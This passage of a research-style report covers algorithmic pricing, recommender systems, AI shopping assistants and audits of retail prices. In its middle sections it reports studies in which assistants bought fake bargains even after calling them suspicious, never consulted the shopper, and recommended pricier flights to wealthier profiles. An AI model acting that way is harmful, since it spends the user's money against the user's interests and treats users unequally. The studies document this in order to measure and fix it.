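A recommendation can change how much people will pay for a product as well as whether they see it. In laboratory experiments published in 2018, Adomavicius and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for digital songs. Recommendation ratings affected the answers even when the researchers assigned the ratings at random. Songs are cheap and the setting was artificial, so the experiments don't show how large the effect would be for a more expensive product, such as a washing machine.

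Exposure causes a more basic problem for a pricing agent, because it changes the sales data the agent uses to estimate demand. Suppose a shop shows a $20 lamp to 1,000 people and 5% of them buy it, for 50 sales. The next week, the pricing agent raises the price to $22, and the recommendation agent happens to show the lamp to 2,000 people. Only 4% buy it, but sales rise to 80.

A pricing agent that uses only total sales will estimate that a 10% price increase raised demand by 60%, and will probably raise the price again. If it uses purchases per display, it will measure a 20% drop, from 5% to 4%, which implies a price elasticity of about −2. The grocery models that estimated positive elasticities had the same kind of error, though probably because of inflation.

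Counting displays doesn't fully solve the problem, because the recommender may have shown the lamp to people who were especially likely to want it, which would make the higher price look less harmful than it is. Showing the lamp to some shoppers at random gives the pricing agent less biased data, so random recommendations can improve prices as well as help products survive.

### Ranking rules that make sellers compete

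Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied marketplace ranking rules that give sellers more exposure when they cut prices. In theory, such rules can lower prices even if sellers are patient and want to collude.

In their simulations with Q-learning sellers, marketplaces could still help shoppers, but doing so might require rules that depend on sellers' past prices and treat sellers unequally. For instance, a marketplace might let the first seller to cut its price keep the better position for a while, even after rivals match the cut. Retaliation would then do less to discourage price cuts.

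Xu, Lee and Tan (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition*, added a recommendation agent to a repeated pricing game like the one Calvano and colleagues used. They used real data to estimate how shoppers search and choose, then compared three ways to select the products on display. The sellers' algorithms charged more when the recommender maximised revenue than when it chose products at random. When it maximised shoppers' benefit, prices were lower and the algorithms did not collude. Prices rose steadily as the researchers gave more weight to revenue.

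A marketplace that takes a commission has a reason to recommend the products that bring in the most revenue per viewer. Suppose it takes 10% and can recommend either a $30 kettle that 5% of viewers will buy or a $20 kettle that 7% will buy. It earns 15 cents per viewer from the $30 kettle and 14 cents from the $20 one, so it recommends the $30 kettle. The seller of the $20 kettle gains no exposure from its lower price.

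Xu and colleagues found that longer recommendation lists could leave shoppers worse off when products differed a lot in style or taste, but helped them when products were much alike. On a short list, an expensive product can lose its place, so its seller has a strong reason to cut the price. A longer list weakens that reason, because the product stays visible and can still sell to people who particularly like it.

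Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a platform that sells places in its ranking. Six sellers offer products of different quality to an AI assistant that buys for the shopper. The platform decides how much its ranking depends on quality and on sellers' bids. Sellers choose their bids and how heavily to fill their descriptions with keywords and persuasive wording. The platform and sellers learn by Q-learning over 20,000 rounds. The assistant follows a fixed formula that starts from quality and price, then adds points for high positions, badges and persuasive wording.

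Affonso measured the benefit to shoppers as the quality of the chosen product minus its price, and compared it with a market where the platform ranks by quality and no seller manipulates its listing:

| Who learns to exploit the assistant | Change in benefit to shoppers |
|---|---|
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | −37.1% |

Sellers' tactics helped shoppers when the platform ranked by quality, because better sellers earned higher margins and could spend more on their descriptions. When the ranking favoured bids, worse sellers could buy the positions where persuasive wording works best, and the lowest-quality seller's share of purchases rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

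Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion" because a platform and its sellers are at different levels of the supply chain and never communicate. This is a broader use of "collusion" than usual. Calvano and colleagues' agents kept prices high by punishing rivals, whereas here the platform and the sellers each profit from the assistant's weaknesses whatever the other does.

In further tests with fixed rankings, sellers' tactics still benefited shoppers when bids made up two-thirds of the ranking, and harmed them only when the ranking depended entirely on bids. Affonso describes this as an on-off switch, but tested nothing between two-thirds and 100%, so the turning point could be anywhere in between. The simulation also gives the platform each product's true quality, which a real platform has to infer from reviews and returns that sellers can manipulate.

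Most of the harm came from the assistant's preference for products near the top of the list. That preference alone reduced shoppers' benefit by 29.4%, so the prediction depends heavily on whether real assistants share it.

### What AI assistants buy

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested language models in a simulated shop. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers shuffled the products, randomly changed their prices, ratings, review counts and labels, and asked each model to buy one. They repeated this 500 times in each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. Affonso used their results to set the strength of the position effect.

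All three main models preferred the top row, but they differed in which columns they favoured. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle two. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to choose it.

The researchers fitted a formula that gives each product a score, from which it calculates the chance that the model picks it. In Claude's formula, the top row adds 1.224 points and the price subtracts 1.623 × ln(price). A seller in the top row could therefore multiply its price by e^(1.224/1.623) = 2.13 and still have the same chance of a sale as in the bottom row. For a $20 lamp, that means charging about $42.50. The same calculation for other advantages gives these price increases:

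| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Average rating 0.1 higher | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

The larger figures are rough because they assume that the formula still holds when a price doubles, but they suggest that how a shop ranks and labels products can affect how much sellers are able to charge. A "Sponsored" label, by contrast, slightly reduced a product's chances, although an advertiser may still gain overall if it pays for a top position.

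The models also sometimes failed to choose the cheapest of eight otherwise identical products. When the price difference was small, GPT-4.1 failed about 9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model, failed in over 63% of trials with a 1% discount, compared with the 87.5% expected from choosing at random. Failures were much less common with a 10% discount, so an assistant is more likely to miss a small saving than a large one.

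Sellers can adapt to the buying models' habits. Allouah and colleagues gave a second model the sales figures and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The rewritten products' market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying. About a quarter of the rewrites made a clear difference, and one phone cover gained 23.6 points.

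Assistants could also concentrate sales. Claude chose the same fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands never sold. If millions of people use the same assistant, a brand that it never picks could lose most of its sales at once. A software update can also change who benefits. One update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top.

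An agent may favour a seller without seeing any prices. In an example from *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), an agent looking for a children's shirt under $50 preferred Walmart's listing to one on eBay. Neither listing gave a price, but the agent considered Walmart "more likely to have under-$50 pricing". A small shop with a lower price could lose the sale this way.

### Vague requests and fake bargains

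An assistant's choice also depends on which information it looks up. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a test of this by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University, who used eight language models in a simulated shop called Tool-Lab. The models had to request each fact about a product separately, such as its price or weight. In some trials, each request cost a simulated $10.

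Weight matters because a bigger pack can have a higher price but cost less per kilogram. A 250 g bag of coffee at $5 costs $20 a kilogram, while a 500 g bag at $8 costs $16. The models chose the coffee with the lowest unit price this often:

| Instruction | Free look-ups | $10 per look-up |
|---|---|---|
| Vague goal | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and look-ups carried a $10 charge, the models often didn't check the weight. A precise instruction prevented most of these mistakes. The charge is artificial, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. But real look-ups take time and computing power, so a company trying to make its assistant cheaper to run could cause the same mistake.

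Asking a shopping agent for the best value can make it more likely to buy a fake deal. In November 2026, Slobodan Manić of the publication No Hacks had nine newer models shop for Christmas presents in invented catalogues. One of the ten listings for each present was a fake, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price a fifth to a quarter of the others'. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* reports that the models bought the fake in 53% of trials when Manić asked for the best value and in 19% when he expressed no preference.

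Position still mattered with these newer models. They bought the fake 65% of the time when it came first in the list and 34% when it came anywhere else. Claude Opus never bought it in 360 attempts, while the cheaper Claude Haiku bought it 60% of the time. In 315 cases a model wrote that an offer looked suspicious, but it still bought the fake in 137 of them. No model asked the shopper about the doubtful deal.

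These rates don't predict how often real customers will lose money. According to *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, Manić ran the models directly instead of through the companies' consumer apps, which may have extra checks. A real marketplace might also remove such a listing.

### More expensive choices for wealthier people

Researchers from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University gave 13 models identical requests from fictional people with different finances, jobs and postcodes. Across 325,000 trials, eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthier people, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds*. Claude Opus 4.8 had the widest gap: the flights it recommended to wealthy profiles cost on average $198 more than those it recommended to low-income ones.

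Some of this difference may be sensible, since a wealthier traveller might prefer a shorter or more comfortable flight, but that doesn't justify it when the traveller asks for the cheapest one. This request reduced Claude's gap to $20, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights that cost wealthy people $208 more. *I ty, Brutusie?*, an article in the Polish newspaper *Rzeczpospolita*, reports that a firm spending limit, such as "under $200", curbed this behaviour in most models.

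Hiding personal data was less reliable. Removing financial details reduced the gap substantially, but hiding employment details increased GPT-5's gap for insurance by 40%. The work has not been peer reviewed, and OpenAI says the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product.

Most of these experiments compare assistants with an ideal shopper. Real shoppers also overlook unit prices and favour products near the top of a page, so an assistant with obvious faults could still improve their choices. *Pocket Expert or Placebo?* (DuBois and Guzman, 2026), a trial registered in August, tests this more directly by randomly assigning people to choose second-hand goods with or without help from a language model.

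### Weak evidence on misquoted prices

Several companies have published tests in which chatbots gave the wrong price. The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* covers one by Product.ai, in which 85% of 913 price answers matched the current listed price. The median error among the wrong answers was $300, which suggests many of the products were expensive.

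The same article describes a test by BeSeenByAI, which sells services that make websites easier for AI systems to read. The company asked three AI assistants for the prices of 136 brands whose websites displayed none. The assistants stated a price in 78.5% of answers, and gave conflicting figures for 39.2% of the sites where a comparison was possible.

The second figure overstates the problem. Staff checked all 38 conflicts by hand and found only ten wrong prices for the right company. Six answers concerned a different business with the same name, and 17 conflicts came from different plans or billing periods. The 38 conflicts imply about 97 comparable sites, so the answers were clearly wrong about the price or the company for roughly 16% of them. Many of the prices also seem to have been for subscriptions, which are harder to quote than the prices of ordinary retail products.

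Product Rise compared Google's AI Mode with its ordinary search and found that products appearing in both were on average 21.6% more expensive in AI Mode, according to Digital Trends' *Google’s AI Mode shows the same products at higher prices*. But only 1.28% of the products in ordinary search also appeared in AI Mode for the same query, so the comparison covers a small and possibly unusual group. Google says it hasn't verified the study and that both services use the same product data. The difference may come from which seller's offer each service displays, since the main seller differed nearly half the time.

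None of these tests shows how often shoppers pay too much. A shopper who is given a wrong price in a chat loses no money if they see the right price at checkout and change their mind, though the error can waste their time or steer them away from a cheaper shop.

### What it costs to constrain a recommender

Constraints on recommendations usually reduce sales, because they replace the product that the software ranks as most likely to sell. The size of the loss depends on how much less likely the replacement is to sell. Suppose a shop makes 100,000 recommendations a week, and 5% of them lead to a sale under its usual ranking, for a total of 5,000 sales. A randomly chosen product would sell only 2% of the time.

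| Constraint | Weekly sales lost |
|---|---|
| Choose 1% of recommendations at random | 30 (0.6%) |
| Choose 20% at random | 600 (12%) |
| Guarantee 50 new products 150 displays each, if they sell 2% of the time | 225 (4.5%) |
| In 20% of recommendations, show a less popular product with a 4.8% chance of selling | 40 (0.8%) |
| Exclude a category and fill its 500 places with products that sell 4.5% of the time | 2 or 3 (0.05%) |

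Random exploration cost nothing in the kettle example because both kettles were equally good. In a large catalogue it can be expensive, so 1% is a more realistic starting point than 20%. The shop also gains information not included in the table. If a random product turns out to sell 8% of the time, the shop can recommend it for months.

An exposure floor guarantees each product a minimum number of displays. If the floor is too low, the shop loses sales and learns almost nothing. A product that sells in 2% of its displays has only an 18% chance of selling at least once in ten displays, and needs about 150 displays to raise that chance to 95%. A shop with thousands of new products should therefore test a few at a time instead of showing all of them briefly.

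Re-ranking loses fewer sales when the shop promotes only those less popular products that are almost as likely to sell as the usual choice. It can't help a product with no sales history, because the software has no good estimate of how likely that product is to sell. Such a product needs a guaranteed minimum of exposure, some random displays or a recommender that uses its description.

A shop might exclude a whole category to prevent hazardous product pairings. It will lose few sales if the category is small and the replacements sell nearly as well, but more if the category is popular.

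Checking stock and price immediately before display may increase sales, because unavailable products no longer take up space on the page. The check slows the page down, so a shop may have to limit it to the few products about to appear. For outside assistants, the shop can put the current price and package size in plain text on the page. In BeSeenByAI's test, assistants disagreed roughly one-sixth as often when the price was clearly visible, although the company has a commercial interest in the result.

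A shop can measure the cost of a constraint by applying it to a random half of its shoppers. The shop should keep sales data from the two halves separate. Otherwise, a product that becomes popular through random displays in one half will also rise in the other half's ranking, and the test will underestimate how much the constraint helps.

### Constraints on shopping assistants

Instructions alone don't remove an assistant's preference for certain positions. Allouah and colleagues told models to ignore position, which made little difference. Also telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and reduced the influence of the "Overall Pick" label on their choices, but some position bias remained.

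Shuffling the list stops a seller from buying a permanent advantage, but it doesn't make the assistant choose better on average. In Manić's experiment, models bought the fake 37% of the time with a shuffled list. Running the same request twice, with the products in a different order, is a better check. If the choice changes, the assistant can show the shopper both options. This takes roughly twice as much computation per decision.

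Ordinary software can enforce a spending limit and calculate the unit price, so neither has to depend on the model. It can also hold a purchase for the shopper's approval if the price is less than, say, half that of similar products. That rule would have caught every fake in Manić's test, but it would also delay some genuine clearance sales.

Testing an assistant before release is fairly cheap. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), language models played the customer and judged the answers for an average of $0.59 a trial, excluding the cost of running the assistant. But simulated customers are a poor guide to what people will buy. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), they completed their shopping tasks with Amazon's assistant Rufus but chose different products than human shoppers did and gave more uniformly positive feedback. Simulated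 customers can help find wrong prices and broken limits, but a shop needs real customers to learn whether its assistant changes what people buy and how much they spend.

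## Prices observed from outside: petrol stations, marketplaces and grocers

Researchers can record the prices a shop charges real customers without its permission. They usually can't see the software that sets those prices, so they have to infer from the prices alone which shops use a pricing agent and what it does.

### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied how it affected stations' margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays. The researchers had detailed price records but no list of the stations that used the software. Firms rarely disclose whether they use it (Assad, Clark and colleagues, *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, 2022).

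The researchers therefore looked for structural breaks, which are sudden and lasting changes in how a station sets its prices. For example, a station might change its price five times a day until May 2017 and nine times a day after that. A break test compares behaviour before and after every possible date and picks the date with the largest difference relative to the station's normal variation. Because the test covers so many dates, it needs a stricter standard of proof than a test of one date chosen in advance, or it would find breaks in random noise.

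Most of the breaks occurred around the time the software became widely available. A new manager could also change how one station sets prices, but that wouldn't explain why so many stations changed at about the same time.

Stations also choose whether to adopt the software, which makes a simple before-and-after comparison unreliable. A station might buy it just as a nearby rival closes, and its margin would then rise even without the software. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions made at brand headquarters, because a station may get software in a network-wide rollout for reasons unrelated to local conditions. This method assumes that the brand's decision affects local margins only through the software. If the brand launched a loyalty scheme at the same time, the estimate would wrongly include the scheme's effect.

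Margins rose after petrol stations adopted pricing agents, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted one.

In a 2020 working paper, Assad and the same co-authors put the increase at 9% for stations with competitors. In two-station markets, margins rose by 28% when both stations adopted and did not change when only one adopted. These percentages are provisional because they predate the journal version, which also covers three-station markets.

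A 28% increase in the margin raises the price by a much smaller percentage. If a station earns 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, the increase adds about 2.2 cents, or 1.6%, to the price, and €1.12 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. Few drivers would notice, and no reasonable price ceiling would block the change.

Margins did not rise at stations with no local rival. Those stations should have benefited too if the software raised margins without weakening competition, for instance by better predicting when drivers need fuel. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a shorter article based on the same research, Clark and Ershov (2023) conclude that adoption "may have softened competition".

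The data don't show how the software did this. The agents may have learned to punish price cuts, as in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, or they may simply have followed rivals' prices quickly. In Brown and MacKay's model, a single faster seller is enough to raise prices, which fits poorly with the finding that nothing changed when only one of two stations adopted the software. But stations without software may have changed their prices quickly by hand.

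A station owner who tries the pricing software while the rival next door still sets prices by hand would probably see no change in margins. Margins rise later, when the rival also adopts the software, and by then the owner has little reason to question the increase. A competition authority would need to know which stations use the software, and with a register of users it would not have to infer this from structural breaks.

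### Detecting repricers on Amazon

Sellers on Amazon don't say whether they use a repricer either. In *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016) tried to identify those who do by looking at how their prices moved. They tracked 1,641 bestselling products in two periods, in autumn 2014 and late summer 2015, and recorded sellers' prices, including shipping, every 25 minutes.

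The researchers chose that interval after a trial in which they checked five products every minute. About 40% of the price changes in the trial came within a minute of the previous one, and old prices sometimes briefly reappeared. A new price can take up to 15 minutes to reach all of Amazon's computers, so the researchers suspected that many of these changes weren't real. They opened a seller account, changed some prices themselves and found that customers couldn't add a product to their basket at an outdated price. Without this check, an auditor could report a price spike that no customer could have paid.

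For each seller and product, the researchers compared the seller's price with three possible targets: the lowest price among the other sellers, the second-lowest, and Amazon's own. They measured each match with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which compares the order of values in two series. If a rival charges $10, $9, $8, $11 and $12 at five successive checks and a seller is always 10 cents cheaper, both series have the same order and ρ = 1. Unrelated prices give a ρ near 0.

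A seller counted as a likely repricer user if ρ was at least 0.7, the result was statistically significant, and the seller had changed the product's price at least 20 times. These criteria identified 543 sellers, which was 2.4% of all sellers in the data and 38% of those that had changed a product's price at least 20 times.

The count depends heavily on the cut-off. Requiring only ten price changes raises it to 918 sellers, or about 4%. The method also misses software that responds to stock or demand instead of rivals' prices. It can wrongly include a person who matches prices by hand, or two sellers whose prices follow the same wholesale cost. Without a list of sellers who actually use pricing software, nobody can calculate the error rate. The data are more than ten years old and cover only bestsellers. Chen and colleagues have published their data and code, so other researchers can try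 different cut-offs.

Of the likely repricers that followed the lowest price, 70% stayed within $1 of it. Of those that followed Amazon's own price, only 40% stayed within $1, and some charged 15–30% more than Amazon. Amazon's commission probably explains part of this gap, since outside sellers pay about 15% in most categories.

Matching the lowest price doesn't always make a product cheap. In one example, a seller that always matched the cheaper of its two rivals went as low as $12 but charged up to 40% more most of the time, because both rivals did too. Two of the sellers set the price and the third copied it, but a shopper who saw three nearly identical prices might take them as a sign of strong competition.

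The researchers also trained a model to predict which seller would get the featured offer, using seven characteristics such as price, customer feedback and whether Amazon was the seller. For products with many sellers, the model was right 75–85% of the time, compared with 50–60% for guessing that the cheapest seller wins. The two price measures accounted for 69% of the model's total feature weights. So a seller that cut its price at that time usually gained exposure, which is the incentive Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest recommend.

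Sellers who probably used repricing software won the featured offer more often than other sellers, even when they weren't the cheapest, and had far more customer feedback. The software may not explain all of this, because successful sellers may be more likely to buy it. Products sold by these probable repricer users also had less stable prices.

### Repricers that push prices back up

Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* uses an event study to compare prices before and after each seller started using a repricing tool. Sellers that adopted a tool cut their prices by 16.93%, and the market price fell by 9.67%, so shoppers benefited at first.

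Constant undercutting is bad for sellers' profits, and companies that sell repricing tools have responded with "resetting" strategies. These regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that competitors will follow. Against a rival that always stays 10 cents cheaper, a reset could work like this:

1. Both sellers start near $20 and undercut each other in steps of 10 cents until the price reaches $15.
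2. The resetting tool raises its own seller's price to $20, perhaps at night, when few people are shopping.
3. The rival's repricer follows its rule and moves to $19.90.
4. The undercutting starts again.

If the steps take equal time, the average price is about $17.50. Without the reset, it would have stayed near $15. The trick relies on the same weakness as the overnight manipulation that Popescu described.

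Resetting works best against few competitors, because one seller that stays at $15 is enough to make the others' increase unprofitable. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, Musolff found that both competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted a resetting strategy. An increase of that size would raise the $18.07 above to $20.13, cancelling the whole benefit of the earlier price cuts. The comparison is rough, because the two estimates cover different sets of products.

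In the model that best fits the data, the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price. Musolff warns that prices could rise significantly if more sellers used such strategies and the available tools did not change. But price cycles were relatively rare, even in a sample of products that each had at least one seller with a repricing tool.

A seller can set a price ceiling to stop its repricer from following a competitor upwards. In the example, a rival with a ceiling of $16 would stay at $16 while the resetting seller asked $20, and the rival would get most of the sales. The rival may still prefer to follow, because it also earns more at $19.90. A ceiling protects the seller from runaway prices caused by a fault, but here the higher price benefits the seller and harms only shoppers.

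Price cycles also complicate outside audits. An auditor who checks every day at noon may always see the same part of the cycle and conclude that the price is stable.

### The Instacart experiment

Petrol and marketplace data contain one price per seller at any moment. To find out whether a seller charges different customers different prices, researchers need several people to check its price at the same time.

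Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025) reports a test of this kind on Instacart. Groundwork, an economic think tank that campaigns on prices, ran it with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the journalism group More Perfect Union. In September 2025, 437 volunteers took part in five sessions, each covering one shop (three Safeways and two Targets).

Four sessions took place by video call. Organisers told volunteers which store to select and helped them put the same 18 to 20 products in their baskets. The volunteers then took screenshots of the prices and filled in a survey, but bought nothing. They chose pickup for Safeway and entered the store's own address for Target, so that delivery to different homes could not affect the prices. In the fifth session, volunteers sat together in a room about a mile from a Safeway in Washington, D.C., and the results were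 similar.

The researchers used only 193 of the 437 submissions. Many of the others were incomplete or showed the wrong shop, package size or quantity. Some volunteers had trouble with the process or refused to create an account.

Of the products tested, 74% had more than one price. The gap between the lowest and highest price for these products averaged 13% and reached 23%. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper.

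Differences between whole baskets were smaller, because a shopper with a high price for one product often had a low price for another. These are the lowest and highest basket totals that Groundwork Collaborative quotes for each shop:

| Shop | Lowest total | Highest total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Target, North Canton | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |
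| Safeway, Washington (one store) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington (another store) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |

Most shoppers fell into groups whose members got identical prices for every product. Saint Paul had seven such groups. This suggests that the software assigned people to ready-made sets of prices rather than calculating a separate price for each person.

Some shoppers also saw different discounts on the same final price. Everyone at the Seattle Safeway could buy a box of saltine crackers for $3.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69. The apparent discount was 33% for some people and 40% for others.

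In November, the researchers ran a further check with 88 volunteers and two products, and found similar price differences at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts. They did not include this check in their main figures.

### How far the $1,200 figure holds

The most widely quoted result is that the price differences could cost a household about $1,200 a year. Groundwork Collaborative based this figure on Instacart's estimate that groceries cost $363 per person per month, or $17,424 a year for four adults. The average difference between basket totals was 7%, which comes to about $1,220 a year.

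The 7% appears to be the gap between the highest and lowest totals, though the gaps in the table average 6.3%. With either figure, a household would pay roughly $1,200 more than another only if it always got the highest price, the other always got the lowest, and it bought all its groceries through Instacart from shops with price differences this large.

The average shopper lost much less. In North Canton, about 63% of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals, 21% saw $87.91 and 13% saw the highest. The average total was about $86, 2% above the lowest. Over a year, 2% comes to roughly $350.

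The cost also depends on whether people stay in the same price group. If Instacart placed a household at random within a 7% range every week, good and bad weeks would largely cancel out, and about 95% of households would finish the year within $100 of the average. If the household stayed in the top group all year, the full $1,200 would be realistic. One session per shop can't show which happens.

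The study also cannot show whether testing raised prices on average. At the Seattle Safeway, 62% of shoppers saw the highest price for a box of Wheat Thins, $4.89, and the rest saw $3.99 to $4.69. If the normal price was $4.89, the test only lowered the price for some shoppers. If it was $4.31, the test raised the price for most of them.

### Instacart's reply, and the cause of the differences

Instacart did not dispute that prices varied. It said ten retail partners were running short, randomised price tests, that most customers saw the standard price, and that the tests used no personal or demographic data. It assigned customers to test groups at random, by product category and location. But it added that consumer-goods manufacturers may use behavioural data to decide on discounts and promotional offers.

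Instacart also said that retailers set and control their own prices on its platform. Target replied that it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not decide what prices appeared there. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added an amount to cover its own costs. It had been testing different amounts, and said those tests had ended. In December 2025 it ended its remaining price tests, amid the public criticism and official scrutiny that followed the report.

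The experiment gives strong evidence that people saw different prices for the same product in the same shop at the same time. This rules out ordinary dynamic pricing as the explanation, because under it everyone pays the same price at a given moment. Leaving out more than half of the submissions makes the exact percentages less certain, but it can't explain the five different prices for eggs.

The evidence about the cause is weaker. The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender, income and how often people used Instacart, and found only small differences that could easily be due to chance. This fits Instacart's claim that it assigned prices at random. With 193 shoppers and a spread of totals like North Canton's, the comparison could probably detect a 1% difference between two groups of equal size, but not a much smaller one. It was also limited to what the researchers asked about,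 which at Safeway did not include shopping history. Instacart says in its marketing that its software can take account of purchase history and household size, but that doesn't prove that these price tests used them.

Instacart ran the tests on purpose, so the price differences were not a side effect, but the damage to customers' trust was closer to one. On its website, Instacart had described the price changes as "negligible" for any one shopper and said that shoppers didn't know they were in an experiment.

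A company that wants to keep testing could limit the gap between its test prices. With a 5% limit, eggs that cost one shopper $3.99 would cost other shoppers at most $4.19. The company could also show everyone the same original price, so that a test can't exaggerate a discount. Tests with smaller price differences take longer to produce useful results, because the effect on sales is harder to distinguish from chance.

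### Audits that could identify a cause

To learn whether a customer trait affects prices, an auditor has to change that trait and keep everything else the same. One way is to create pairs of accounts that differ only in, say, whether they usually buy expensive brands, and have both request prices for the same basket at the same moment. The auditor also needs some pairs of identical accounts. If prices differ within those pairs, the shop is probably running random tests, and the auditor has to separate any effect of the trait from that variation.

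This doesn't require many observations if the effect is consistent. Suppose 20 pairs receive different totals, and the account that buys expensive brands gets the higher total in 16 of them. If the shop assigned prices at random, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 1.2% of the time. A split of 12 to 8 would be weak evidence, since chance alone produces one at least that uneven about half the time.

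A newly invented account has little history, and a shop's software may treat it as suspicious. Real volunteers avoid this problem but differ from one another in many ways at once. Using both methods would be stronger than using either alone.

The 2026 test of AI models by Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University used a version of this matched design, so the researchers could attribute the more expensive recommendations to the personal details they varied. Product Rise's comparison of Google's AI Mode with ordinary search is harder to interpret because it matched products but not sellers.

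### Electronic shelf labels and surge pricing

Price differences online have added to fears that physical shops will use electronic shelf labels for surge pricing, such as charging more for bottled water just before a storm. Ioannis Stamatopoulos, Robert Sanders and Robert Bray looked for surge pricing at an unnamed US grocery chain that started installing the labels in October 2022.

UC San Diego's *New Research Debunks Fears of Supermarket Surge Pricing with Electronic Shelf Labels* (2025) describes a working paper that covers 114 stores in four states and more than 180 million observations. The stores installed electronic shelf labels at different times, up to mid-2024, so the researchers could compare stores that already had them with stores that didn't yet. This helps separate the effect of the labels from inflation, which affected all the stores.

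They searched for short, unexplained price increases. A product that goes from $4 to $5 and back to $4 within days could be an example. One that goes from $5 to $4 and back to $5 has probably been on sale. Confusing the two would make the end of every promotion look like a surge.

Before the labels, about 0.005% of products, or one in 20,000, had such an increase on a given day. *New study finds little evidence of surge pricing* (Jacobs) reports that the share was 0.0006 percentage points higher afterwards. In a store with 40,000 products, that would mean 2.2 suspicious increases a day instead of 2. Coupons in the News (2025) reports that an average of 4.5% of prices changed each day, so the same store would change about 1,800 prices a day for all reasons. That percentage barely changed after the labels arrived.

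Most of the short-term price changes came from manufacturers' promotions, which retailers usually plan well in advance. Prices also changed across the whole chain at once, not in individual stores with high demand. Stamatopoulos argues that surge pricing would be irrational for a grocer, which depends on customers coming back every week. He adds in *Digital Shelf Labels* that shops find it very hard to measure how customers respond to a price, so they couldn't reliably calculate a profitable surge.

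Digital labels can also lead to more price cuts. *Digital Labels Can Help Grocers Waste Less Food*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that a British grocer changed prices 54% more often after it introduced the labels for 940 perishable products. The labels showed a base price, with discounts added as food approached its expiry date. Someone who counted price changes without checking their direction could mistake these discounts for surge pricing.

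The US study is good evidence that installing labels did not lead this chain to use surge pricing, but weaker evidence about other chains and about what this one may do once customers are used to the labels. It tested a way of displaying prices, not a pricing agent, and a chain that gave an agent control of its labels might behave differently. A search for brief increases would also miss personal offers in a shop's app or a slow rise in all prices.

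Newsday reports that an Arizona lawmaker has proposed a ban on electronic labels. Such a ban would not have prevented the price differences in the Instacart experiment, because none of the five shops had electronic labels at the time. A narrower rule could forbid price increases during opening hours but still allow cuts. It would stop a shop from suddenly raising prices on a hot afternoon but let it sell yesterday's bread at half price.

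## Retailers' own reports: price bounds, alarms and live tests

A retailer's engineers can see data that outside researchers can't, including prices that an agent proposed but other software blocked. Some have described their systems in technical papers, though companies have little reason to publish their failures.

In a careful system, a price goes through five steps:

1. Software checks the cost, stock and competitor data for errors.
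2. The agent proposes a price.
3. Software compares the proposal with the price bounds and the rate limit, and corrects or rejects it if necessary.
4. An alarm holds back unusual prices for a person to review, and the shop publishes the rest.
5. After publication, software monitors prices and sales, and someone restores the old price if there is a fault.

### How Alibaba limits a language model's prices

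Alibaba's language-model system, which Ma and colleagues call AIGP, prices new products on Tao Factory, a marketplace within the shopping site Taobao. The model takes about a minute per product but handles many at once, so it prices roughly 200,000 products in about seven hours overnight. The new prices take effect the next day.

The model doesn't choose a price directly. If d is the share of the list price that customers paid yesterday, the model proposes a change, a, to that share. Two limits apply:

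−0.2 ≤ a ≤ 0.2 and 0.5 ≤ d + a ≤ 1.0.

The first is a rate limit and the second is a price bound. If a proposed change breaks either, the software changes it to the nearest permitted value. It raises any change below max(−0.2, 0.5 − d) to that value, and lowers any change above min(0.2, 1.0 − d) to that value.

Suppose a product sells at 85% of list and the model proposes a cut of 30 percentage points. The rate limit allows only 20 points, so the new price is 65% of list. If the product already sells at 60% of list, the price bound stops the same cut at 50% of list.

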